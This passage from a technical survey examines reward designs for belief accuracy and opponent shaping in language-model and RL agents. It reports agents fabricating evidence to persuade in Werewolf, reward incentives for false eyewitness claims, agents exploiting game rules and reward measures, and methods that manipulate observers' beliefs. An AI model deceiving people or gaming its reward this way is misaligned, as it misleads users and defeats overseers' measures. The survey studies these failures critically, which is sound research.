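In a test with people, sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six AI agents. They cast an average of 1.58 votes per game against each ReAct agent and 1.08 against each ReAct agent with the rewriter. For the stronger agent, the rewriter reduced the average from 0.54 to 0.39. The rewritten messages seem to have made people less suspicious, though this doesn't show that people replied as the stand-in predicted.

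Training also made the messages longer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues think the rewriter added rhetorical detail to increase its reward, and suggest penalizing length.

### Evidence and assertion earn the same reward

Two sample games from *The Stackelberg Speaker* show that the persuasion reward depends little on the quality of an argument. In a game of Werewolf, a player who could inspect others had learned that Player 5 was a werewolf and said so in a draft message. The rewritten message left out the inspection, which protected the speaker from the werewolves, and argued instead that Player 5's "quick, silent agreement" with another player was suspicious. Player 5 had agreed out loud, but the next player found the argument convincing and promised to vote for Player 5.

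In a game of One Night, the werewolf's rewritten message offered a plausible but flawed theory about which players had swapped roles. The message was meant to prompt an expression of confusion, and the next player did say it was confused. The same kind of reward can thus favour both a weak argument for a true conclusion and a misleading argument that leaves a listener knowing less.

The Among Us reward at least favours true conclusions, because it measures belief in the real impostor. But it also favours overstatement. Suppose there are two suspects, Green and Blue, and a crewmate is rightly 60 per cent sure that Green is the impostor. A listener starts at 50 per cent. Saying "I suspect Green" would raise the listener's belief to 60 per cent, while falsely saying "I saw Green do it" would raise it to 95 per cent. The table gives the speaker's average reward from this listener, allowing for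 the 40 per cent chance that the impostor is Blue:

| Message | Listener's belief in Green | Reward for change in probability | Reward for change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I suspect Green" | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "I saw Green do it" | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.09 | −0.54 |

Sarkar and colleagues reward the change in probability, and under that reward the false claim earns more than four times as much. The speaker's best strategy is to make the listener certain that the more likely suspect is guilty, however slight the difference. Rewarding the change in log-probability would remove that incentive, because the average reward is highest when the listener ends up exactly as confident as the speaker. The persuasion reward also uses logarithms, but it doesn't remove the incentive because it applies them to the reply the speaker wants rather than to the truth.

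Using logarithms would discourage exaggeration but not invention. A made-up sighting that raised the listener's belief to exactly 60 per cent would earn as much as an honest statement of suspicion. To penalise invention, a designer would have to check claims separately. This would be feasible for simple claims in Among Us, since the game records who was in each room and what each crewmate saw.

Listeners that are still learning may offer some protection against false claims. If crewmates often say "I saw Green do it" when they are only guessing, training on the listening loss will lead other players to give such claims less weight. Lying then earns less reward, but the others will also be less likely to believe a crewmate who did see the murder.

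## Rewarding progress in the agent's own beliefs

An agent can also be rewarded for making its own beliefs more accurate. It questions another party to find a hidden fact, such as a secret word or a patient's illness, and its reward depends on how much the probability it assigns to the correct answer rises. The training program needs the correct answer to calculate this reward. The other party is usually a second language model that is given the answer and told to reply honestly, so the agent doesn't face anyone trying to deceive or beat it.

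### A reward for each useful answer

Auzina and colleagues developed their method, ΔBelief-RL, on Twenty Questions. The agent has 20 turns to find a common English noun by asking yes-or-no questions, which Qwen3-14B answers. After each answer, the program adds an elicitation prompt that asks for the secret word. It then reads $b_t$, the probability that the agent's model gives to the true word. The belief reward for the turn is

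$$\lambda\,\max(0,\ \log b_t-\log b_{t-1})$$

Suppose the word is "honeycrisp" and the agent gives it a probability of 0.001. Learning that the word is a kind of apple raises this to 0.05, a log gain of ln 50 ≈ 3.91. If the next answer raises it to 0.10, the gain is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The logarithm measures proportional change, so the agent can earn a large reward for an early question that rules out most of the dictionary, even if it is still far from sure of the word.

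The full reward also includes an end-of-game reward with a weight of 2, and penalties of 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The turn-by-turn GRPO update applies only to the text of the questions. It changes the agent's beliefs indirectly, because the same model parameters produce both the questions and the beliefs.

Giving zero reward instead of a negative one when belief falls can reward wavering, as an earlier example showed. It also removes the penalty for being misled. If a lie lowered the agent's belief in the truth from 0.4 to 0.1, the agent would lose no belief reward. This hardly matters when the answerer is honest, but it would matter in Werewolf, where some players lie.

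### Results in Twenty Questions and beyond

The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model never won, so Auzina and colleagues first trained their models on winning games played by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then compared reinforcement learning with and without the belief reward:

| Training | Success, 1.7 billion parameters | Success, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
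| Reinforcement learning without belief reward | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% or 35.65% |

The work gives two figures for the larger ΔBelief-RL model, and either is a clear improvement. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, without special training, won 14.35 per cent of games in the same test.

However, some of the gain may come from finer credit assignment and not from the belief reward. ΔBelief-RL calculates a separate advantage for each turn, while the version without the belief reward gives every turn in a game the same advantage.

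The trained agents also took advantage of a rule that ended the game in success whenever a question mentioned the secret word. An agent could ask whether the word was a vegetable such as a carrot, an onion or a potato, which tests a category and three guesses in one turn. Auzina and colleagues describe this as the best policy for their environment. The agents without the belief reward played by the same rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain the gap, but it makes the success rate a less direct measure of deduction.

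Transfer tests are useful here because some of them banned this tactic. In Guess My City, where the program rejected questions that proposed several cities, ΔBelief-RL led by 3.6 percentage points with the smaller model and 12.6 with the larger one. In a customer-service task that required diagnosing a fault, it led by 5.06 and 11.13 points. Its largest leads, 24.5 and 28.5 points, were in a murder mystery that had no such checks and at most five suspects.

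Changing the answerer had little effect. The 4-billion-parameter model won 35.65 per cent of games with the answerer from training, 31.18 per cent with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 37.64 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. The model had evidently learned more than the habits of one partner. But all three answerers were trying to help, so this is much weaker evidence than a test against an unfamiliar opponent would give.

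Sample conversations also show that a cooperative simulator can be unreliable. In one customer-service game, an agent trained without the belief reward kept asking about the make of a car, and the simulated customer called it a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again. In a murder mystery, another such agent invented a rival trader called Kazi, and the simulator made him part of the story. An agent that trains with partners like these has little chance to learn when to doubt an answer.

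### How heavily to weight the belief reward

Auzina and colleagues varied λ in Twenty Questions and found that 0.05 and 0.1 worked best, with the highest validation performance at 0.1. Training collapsed at 0.5 and above. Their explanation is that the change in log belief has no upper limit while the reward for winning is fixed, so λ has to bring the two to a similar size.

The reported figures fit this explanation. Raw changes in log belief ranged from about −22 to 24. At λ = 0.1, the largest rise adds 2.4 to the reward, close to the end-of-game weight of 2. At λ = 0.5 it adds 12, so one jump in belief can earn several times as much reward as finding the word. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the other rewards, and 0.5 is not a general limit.

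They do not describe which questions the collapsed agents asked. The agents may have found questions that raised their measured belief without leading to the word, or the large rewards may have made the training updates unstable. Plotting belief and success together would help distinguish these explanations. If belief kept rising while success fell, the agents were probably exploiting the measure. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, which applies the same kind of log-probability measure to Twenty Questions, reports that this measure can reveal reward hacking in trained models.

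### Reading the belief from a frozen model

ΔBelief-RL uses the model being trained both to ask questions and to measure their value. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) defends this choice for agents that ask users to clarify a request. A separate model may know different things, so an answer that helps it may not help the agent. The method blocks gradients through the belief measurement, so an update can't directly increase the reward by changing the measurement, but the measurement can still drift between updates.

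Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, instead read the belief from a frozen reference model, the same one that the KL penalty uses. Dou's reasons are that the measure stays fixed as the agent learns, the reference model is already part of the training set-up, and the results are stable and reproducible.

The task was HotpotQA, in which a question requires facts from more than one document. There is no other party to question. A 3-billion-parameter agent chooses documents to read over at most three turns and then answers. Each document earns

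$$r_t=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_t)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_{t-1})$$

where *q* is the question, *y*\* the correct answer and $e_1,\dots,e_t$ the documents read so far. The reward can be negative, so a misleading document costs the agent something.

This formula doesn't include the agent's own writing, so Dou's agent can raise the score only by choosing different documents. That avoids another loophole present in Twenty Questions, where the model's belief is computed from a transcript that includes its own questions, so a question could make a word more probable just by mentioning related words.

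But the frozen model measures what the documents reveal, not what the agent has learned from them. An agent can open the right document, ignore it, and still earn the reward. Dou's results hint at this gap. Attempts with malformed output earned no credit for their answer, yet their total gain averaged 2.97, compared with 2.10 for well-formed wrong answers and 4.06 for correct ones. The malformed attempts also had more turns in which to collect gains, so the figures don't show that they chose better documents.

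Training with the belief reward was much more stable. The score was F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and the correct one:

| Training step | GRPO on the final answer only | With the frozen-model belief reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.430 | 0.429 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.432 |
| 150 | 0.000 | 0.471 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.518 |

Without the belief reward, the model produced malformed output increasingly often, until every attempt received the same penalty of −2. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it could no longer learn. The belief reward prevented this by giving attempts different rewards.

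That doesn't show that measuring beliefs was necessary. Dou suggests that any intermediate reward with enough variation might have worked, but did not test one. Each group contained only two attempts, which makes identical rewards far more likely than in an ordinary GRPO group. Each method also had only one training run. Between steps 100 and 200, F1 rose while exact matches with the correct answer fell from 24.2 to 15.0 per cent, so the later gains came from partly correct answers.

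### Computing or grading the belief

In some puzzles, the program can calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe, so it doesn't need a model's estimate. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a secret number by questioning a truthful oracle. The main reward was the share of remaining candidates that an answer ruled out. If 100 numbers are possible, learning that the secret is even rules out 50 and earns 0.5. Asking the same question again earns nothing. The model found the number about as often as the much larger commercial models in the comparison.

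This reward can't drift, and the agent can't raise it by becoming overconfident. But it requires a list of candidates and a clear rule for eliminating them, which few conversations provide. Like a frozen model, it also gives credit for an informative answer whether or not the agent uses the answer.

*ABBEL* trains the use of evidence more directly. At each turn, the agent writes a new summary of its beliefs from its previous summary, its last action and the new observation. It then chooses its next action from the new summary alone. Anything missing from the summary is lost, so the written belief affects play. Without special training, large models made mistakes such as assuming that a code couldn't repeat a digit, and carried them into later turns.

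To train the model to write better summaries, the program has it write several from the same starting point, grades them and uses GRPO to compare the grades. The first test was Combination Lock, in which the agent guesses a three-character code and learns which characters are right or in the wrong place. A summary scored 1 if it listed exactly the characters still possible at each position and 0 otherwise. A 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 10.8 wrong guesses without this grading and 9.0 with it, compared with 9.7 for an agent that could see the full history.

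This grade rewards a belief for fitting the evidence, whereas ΔBelief-RL rewards it for approaching the truth, which can happen by luck. Suppose two codes remain equally likely and an agent becomes 95 per cent sure of one for no reason. ΔBelief-RL gives it ln(0.95/0.5) ≈ 0.64 if it happens to be right and nothing if it is wrong, an average reward of 0.32 before weighting. In Combination Lock, a summary that dropped the other code would score 0 whether or not the remaining code was right.

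Most tasks have no exact list to check against, so *ABBEL* used a general grader for a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user before writing code. The grader scores a summary by the probability the model assigns to the user's latest reply after reading the summary. The share of tasks in which the code passed every test rose from 31.4 to 35.6 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for an agent with the full history.

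An agent could score well on this measure by copying the reply word for word into its summary, which would preserve the information without showing any understanding of it. The graded agents did write longer summaries. *ABBEL* attributes this to more useful content, and the better code supports that view, but measuring how much text the agents copied would make the case stronger.

*Agent-BRACE* (2026) penalises one kind of padding, which is keeping claims in the written belief after they stop being true. Part of its reward is the share of new information that the belief includes, multiplied by the share of the belief's claims that are still current. A belief that includes three of four new facts but has one outdated claim in ten scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. Copying everything raises the first share, but outdated claims lower the second.

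### When good questions earn nothing

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that agents trained on final outcomes alone can get better results without learning to ask better questions. They call this problem information self-locking. An agent needs to choose informative questions and update its beliefs from the answers, and weakness in either skill makes the other harder to learn.

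Suppose, in an invented example, that asking an informative question raises an agent's chance of a correct diagnosis from 40 to 70 per cent if the agent uses the answer well, but only to 43 per cent if it mostly ignores the answer. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes roughly a hundred times as many games as detecting one of 30, so the reward barely distinguishes the good question from a useless one. The agent then asks fewer good questions and has less evidence for learning how to update its beliefs.

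Zou and colleagues measured how informative the agent's questions were separately from how well it updated its beliefs. In MediQ, an agent reads a short description of a patient, asks questions and chooses a diagnosis. They counted the new clinical facts that each question revealed. For belief updating, they tracked the gap between the agent's score for the right diagnosis and its score for the strongest alternative. A second task, in which the agent estimates a user's preferences by asking the user to compare items, had similar measures. In both tasks the reward rose during training, but belief updating improved only a little, and the questions became no more informative or got worse.

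To find the cause, they kept the agent's questions and their answers fixed but replaced its belief updates with those of a stronger model or a hand-written rule. The quality of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the reward. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the only difference was how well the answers were used.

Another test replaced every patient's reply in MediQ with "Unknown". Accuracy fell from 41.25 to 30.50 per cent before reinforcement learning, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 per cent after it. The trained agent was more accurate but depended less on what the patient said. It also kept its first judgement more often, with a consistency score of 92.8, up from 78.7 before training. Some of this could be harmless, since an agent that gets more from the opening description has less to learn from questions. But an agent that settles on a diagnosis before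 the patient replies will do badly when the description is misleading.

They also proved a limit on how fast such an agent can escape. Let *I* be how much a perfect reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, and *C* the total of all rises in the agent's own belief in the truth. When both are small, and under several technical assumptions, one update of step size η improves them by at most about

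$$\Delta I\le\eta\,\alpha\,C\qquad\qquad \Delta C\le\eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C)$$

where α, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task. Better questions need good belief updating, so a low *C* holds back *I*, and low values of both hold back *C*.

ΔBelief-RL rewards almost the same quantity as *C*, but uses logarithms. A belief reward gives feedback sooner than the final outcome, but if the agent ignores the answer to a good question, its belief doesn't change and the question still gets no reward. ΔBelief-RL could therefore suffer from self-locking too, although Zou and colleagues did not test it. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* found that Qwen3 models updated their beliefs poorly in Twenty Questions even when question quality was held equal, and that fine-tuning taught them to update coherently. The example games that Auzina and colleagues used before reinforcement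 learning may have mattered for this reason. Measuring belief with a frozen model or a list of candidates would still reward the good question, but it would not teach the agent to use the answer.

### Moving credit towards useful steps

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, adjusts the advantages and leaves the reward unchanged. It labels a question +1 if the question draws out new information and −1 if it doesn't. It labels a belief update +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the truth rises and −1 if it falls. Within each conversation, the positive steps split a bonus of λ equally, and the negative steps split a penalty of λ the same way. With three useful questions and one useless one, each useful question gains λ/3 and the useless one loses λ. The adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between steps without changing the conversation's total.

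The labels give only the direction of a change in confidence, so a large jump counts no more than a small one. This avoids the problem of scale in ΔBelief-RL, but an agent can still earn credit for a groundless change in confidence that happens to be toward the truth.

AREW beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in average reward out of 100:

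| Task | Outcome reward only | Labels for questions | Labels for questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation, three attributes per question | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |

The first row fits the theory well, because better questions helped only modestly until the agent also learned to use the answers. The exception is the easy troubleshooting task, where adding belief labels slightly lowered the score.

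Zou and colleagues then flipped some of the labels at random to see how accurate they had to be. Their theory predicts that labels help whenever they are right more than half the time, weighted by importance. In the preference task, flipping 10 per cent of labels cut the score from 80.3 to 40.0, but flipping 20 per cent gave 65.0. Flipping half, which makes the labels uninformative, still gave 30.3, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training. These uneven results suggest that scores vary a lot between runs. They are also consistent with Dou's suggestion that variation in the training signal can help by itself. In hard troubleshooting, random labels gave almost no benefit (23.3 compared with 21.3), as the theory predicts.

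*T3* (2025) offers a simpler remedy for the same trap. It ends a training conversation once the agent's faulty beliefs have led it to ask uninformative questions, so the useless turns that would follow don't distort the credit given to earlier ones.

A customer-service test shows how self-locking can develop with a helpful partner. The agent could fix telephone faults with its own tools or ask a simulated customer to carry out repairs. With ordinary training, the agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This solved some problems and earned early rewards, but the agent made little progress on faults that only its own tools could fix. With AREW, it kept using its tools, and its average reward after the same amount of training was 0.50, compared with 0.20 under ordinary training.

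## Using opponents' beliefs and learning without a separate reward

A designer can use information about opponents without rewarding the agent for it. The agent maximises only the task reward, but each update accounts for how other players will learn or what they will come to believe. An accurate belief then increases the agent's reward only if it helps the agent win. Most of these methods are forms of opponent shaping.

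### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA, for small reinforcement-learning agents. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as fixed. Agent 1 adjusts its parameters θ₁ to increase V¹(θ₁, θ₂), its expected task reward against an opponent with parameters θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

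$$V^1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Here Δθ₂ is the learning step the opponent is about to take to increase its own reward V², and η is the opponent's learning rate. Agent 1 doesn't choose that step, but its behaviour affects which step would increase V². LOLA includes this effect in agent 1's gradient.

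Suppose agent 2 does favours at rate *c* and agent 1 returns each one with probability *r*. A favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, so V¹ = 3*c* − *rc* and V² = 3*rc* − *c*. Let *r* and *c* both be 0.5. An ordinary learner in agent 1's position accounts only for the direct effect of *r* on V¹, which falls by 0.5 per unit of *r*, so it returns fewer favours. Once *r* drops below one third, doing favours lowers V², so agent 2 does fewer too and cooperation collapses.

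LOLA adds a second term to the gradient. Agent 1 gains 2.5 for each unit increase in *c*, and each unit of *r* adds 3 to agent 2's incentive to do favours. If agent 2's learning rate is 0.1, the term is 2.5 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.75. This is larger than the loss of 0.5, so agent 1 returns more favours out of self-interest.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, defecting earns a player a higher reward whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's previous move.

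LOLA models the opponent as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA often fails with neural networks, partly because two opponents that behave identically can produce different updates if their parameters differ.

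Language models add a problem of cost. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, note that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. They use a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces agent 1's usual advantage at turn *t* with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage, the sum covers agent 1's earlier advantages, and β sets the weight of the new term. Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.2 for agent 1 and 1 for the opponent, with β = 0.5 and γ = 1. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is 1.2 and the update encourages the helpful action. If they add up to −2, the total is −0.8 and the update discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help when play has gone well for it and to stop helping when it has gone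 badly.

Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment on language models in the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. Ordinary training on each agent's own task reward produced greedy play in all three games. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned higher combined rewards and resisted exploitation by greedy agents. The method requires access to the opponent's rewards during training, but not when the finished model plays.

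### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) presents ShapeLLM, a method in which one language model (the shaper) plays a learning opponent for long enough to encounter the effects of its own behaviour on what the opponent learns. This avoids modelling the opponent's learning step. Both players use Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and choose each move by writing a single token, such as C or D.

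A training trial has five episodes of 20 rounds each. The opponent updates its weights after every episode to increase its reward per episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all 100 rounds. The shaper can therefore benefit from giving up reward early if that changes what the opponent learns.

The shaper's prompt contains the rules and payoffs, both players' moves in the previous round, and a count of each outcome so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The opponent's prompt leaves out the counts. The counts carry over between episodes, so they give the shaper indirect evidence of how the opponent is changing. This evidence is coarse because a total doesn't show whether the opponent cooperated recently or only at the start.

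The table gives average reward per round after training. In matching pennies, the shaper wins if the two choices match and the opponent wins if they differ. In chicken, going straight beats swerving, but both players lose heavily if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
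|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper came close to the maximum reward of 4 by defecting against an opponent that kept cooperating. During training it first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally withdrew it slowly. The opponent could have raised its reward from about 0.1 to 1 by defecting, but by then it may have been trying defection too rarely to discover this. If so, the result depends as much on the opponent's poor exploration as on the shaper's skill.

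Matching pennies shows a similar weakness. The players choose at the same time, so the shaper can win almost every round only if it can predict the opponent's next move with near certainty from what it has seen. The opponent had become predictable, although unpredictable play would have protected it.

Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the extra information in the prompt could explain the results. They gave the outcome counts to one of two ordinary learners, but reset the counts after each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the results barely changed. In chicken, the player with the counts usually won, but it always lost after new action labels changed the opponent's initial behaviour.

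Counts from a single episode are therefore not enough. But unlike this player, the shaper remembered earlier episodes, maximised reward over the whole trial, and used different training settings, including a learning rate ten times lower in the prisoner's dilemma. The control doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

The shapers also succeeded against opponents that began with different tendencies to cooperate, but Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent. None of these tests shows whether a trained shaper could succeed against an opponent it hadn't trained with.

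In the stag hunt, 90 per cent of the runs with two ordinary learners settled on hare, while every run with a shaper settled on stag without any change to the payoffs. In the last row of the table, however, the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. The extra 3 is an auxiliary reward, so the shaper no longer learned from the original task reward alone. The bonus alone didn't produce cooperation, since two ordinary learners still defected.

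Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' rewards. This created a new equilibrium in which the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a defector, the shaper's summed reward is 4 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects, so it cooperates. The opponent still gets more by defecting, so it has no reason to change.

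### Shaping beliefs through the task reward

LOLA and ShapeLLM shape how an opponent learns from one update to the next. In a hidden-role game, an agent can also shape what others believe within a single game. Bayesian belief manipulation does this with a separate reward for hiding the agent's role. In D-BOS, a method from Sane and colleagues, the agent learns from the task reward whether to hide or reveal its role. The D-BOS agents are small neural networks, not language models.

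The agent keeps an estimate of how likely each observer thinks each of its possible roles is. After every action, it updates this list of probabilities, **b**, with Bayes' rule in the form

$$\mathbf{b}_{t+1}=\text{softmax}(\boldsymbol{\ell}_t+\log\mathbf{b}_t)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\ell}_t$ lists the log-probabilities that a player in each role would have taken the action. The softmax function exponentiates each entry and divides by the total.

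Suppose an observer in Avalon thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent is a spy. The agent rejects a proposed team, which a spy would do with probability 0.6 and a loyal player with probability 0.3. The two entries are

$$\ln 0.6+\ln 0.4\approx-1.43\qquad\qquad \ln 0.3+\ln 0.6\approx-1.71$$

Exponentiating them gives 0.24 and 0.18. Dividing each by their total, 0.42, gives a 57 per cent chance that the agent is a spy and a 43 per cent chance that it is loyal.

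This form makes it easy to calculate how changing the agent's policy would change the belief. The derivative of the belief in "spy" with respect to the spy's log-probability of rejecting is 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.245. If spies rejected such teams with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, a rejection would raise suspicion to about 53 per cent instead of 57.

To find out whether lower suspicion helps the agent, the program trains a critic, a network that predicts future task reward from the agent's observation and the observers' estimated beliefs. Suppose the critic predicts that the agent's reward would fall by 4 points if suspicion rose from 0 to 1. The derivative of predicted reward is then −4 × 0.245 ≈ −0.98, so the update makes spies less likely to reject such teams. If the observer were an ally who would play better after recognising the agent, the critic's slope would be positive and the update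 would make rejection more likely.

D-BOS can apply the belief update *k* times before consulting the critic. Its loss is

$$L=-V_\phi(o_{t+k},\mathbf{B}_{t+k})$$

where $V_\phi$ is the critic, $o_{t+k}$ is the agent's observation *k* steps later, and $\mathbf{B}_{t+k}$ contains the estimated beliefs of all the observers at that point. The gradient runs from the critic back through the *k* belief updates to the agent's policy, while the critic stays fixed. The program then adds this gradient to an ordinary PPO update on the task reward.

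Looking further ahead connects an action with its later effects on belief, but errors accumulate. Sane and colleagues prove that if each log-probability is wrong by at most ε, the errors in an observer's estimated beliefs add up to at most 2*k*ε after k updates. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 after one update and 0.5 after five. Their bound on the gradient error also grows as a belief approaches certainty.

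### Results in small agents

Sane and colleagues tested D-BOS in Avalon, in Rescue-the-General (the game in which a red player hunts a general) and in a coin-collecting game. Most versions used the agent's own observation as a stand-in for what every observer sees. Two further versions in Avalon used a separate network to predict each observer's view. The table gives means and standard errors:

| Training | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Avalon, win rate | Coin game, return |
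|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 1 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 3 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, *k* = 5 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS with predicted views, *k* = 1 | not tested | 0.557 ± 0.048 | not tested |
| D-BOS with predicted views, *k* = 3 | not tested | 0.507 ± 0.012 | not tested |

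The clearest gain came from predicting each observer's view in Avalon. All three runs with *k* = 1 won at least 49 per cent of games, while no run using only the task reward won more than 40 per cent. Increasing *k* to 3 didn't help, so the gain seems to have come from better estimates of what each observer saw, not from looking further ahead.

In Rescue-the-General, the average win rate doubled with *k* = 3, but the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. With *k* = 5, the win rate fell below that of ordinary training, as one would expect from the error bound. Every method also did worse late in training as the opposing team improved.

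D-BOS showed almost no benefit in the coin game. Two versions scored slightly below ordinary training, and the third scored higher by less than its standard error. The agent's hidden role changes every episode, and the agent can signal its role only by moving, so observers have little evidence to interpret.

Each agent faced opponents that had trained alongside it, so a high win rate could reflect weak opponents as well as a strong agent. Sane and colleagues leave open whether the strategies would work against unfamiliar players.

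### Learning about a partner through an auxiliary loss

Agents can also learn about others through an auxiliary loss, without a separate reward. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used one to train small reinforcement-learning agents to predict their teammates' movements and future rewards. Performance in two cooperative games improved by an average of 16 per cent.

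*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) applied the idea to pairs of 4-billion-parameter language models. Its method, BCMAAC, gives each agent a structured record of what it has seen and heard, in addition to the usual text. A small network, the belief encoder, turns this record into a summary that carries forward from turn to turn, and the language model uses the summary to choose its response. During training, a critic also uses both agents' summaries to predict the team's future reward.

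The encoder learns partly from two auxiliary losses:

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda_b L_b+\lambda_p L_p$$

The first, $L_b$, trains it to predict hidden facts about the task, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge. The second, $L_p$, trains it to predict which of four types of action the partner will take: building, scouting, communicating or doing nothing. After each training game, the program gets the right answers from the record of play and the environment's hidden state. The finished agents don't need these answers or the critic.

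The prediction losses update only the encoder, so an agent gets no reward for steering its partner into predictable actions. In Oguntola and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the prediction reward could change how the agents moved.

The table compares BCMAAC with a method that has a shared critic but no belief encoder. The two middle columns show results with only one of the auxiliary losses. All scores are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

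| Task (test cases) | No belief encoder | Partner's action only | Task facts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft (7) | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft (3) | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Searching in two languages (30) | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Combining text and tables (15) | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone (15) | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
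| Editing files (13) | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Using both losses gave the best average on every task. Predicting task facts helped more than predicting the partner's action on five of the six tasks. The exception was bridge building, where the agents build towards each other from opposite sides and need to coordinate each section.

However, the comparison doesn't include a version with the encoder but neither loss, so some of the improvement over the first column may come from the structured record, which the simpler method doesn't receive. Comparing the last column with the two before it is fairer because all three versions have the encoder. In that comparison, predicting the partner's action added 1.6 to 9.6 points, and predicting task facts added 2.3 to 13.0.

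The test sets are also very small, especially the three bridge maps. In the two-language search, a single trained agent scored 51.9 per cent, so having a partner made little difference. Chen and colleagues report how well the teams did their tasks, but not how accurate the predictions were. Even accurate predictions would show limited understanding, since an agent can predict that its partner will communicate without knowing why.

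### How these methods can still fail

Without a reward for belief scores, an agent has no direct incentive to inflate them, but the reward predictions used in training can still distort its behaviour. In early ShapeLLM experiments, the part of the model that predicts future reward had to estimate returns over a whole trial, and its errors dominated the updates. Some agents learned to write illegal tokens, which earn a fixed penalty whatever the opponent does, because this made future reward easier to predict. Garcia Segura and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the prediction error much less weight.

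D-BOS depends on its critic in a similar way. If the critic overestimates the value of being trusted, the agent will seek trust even when that makes it less likely to win, much as it would if a belief reward had too large a weight. Unlike a fixed bonus, the critic keeps learning from actual results, so it can correct the mistake, but only if the agent still visits situations that reveal the error.

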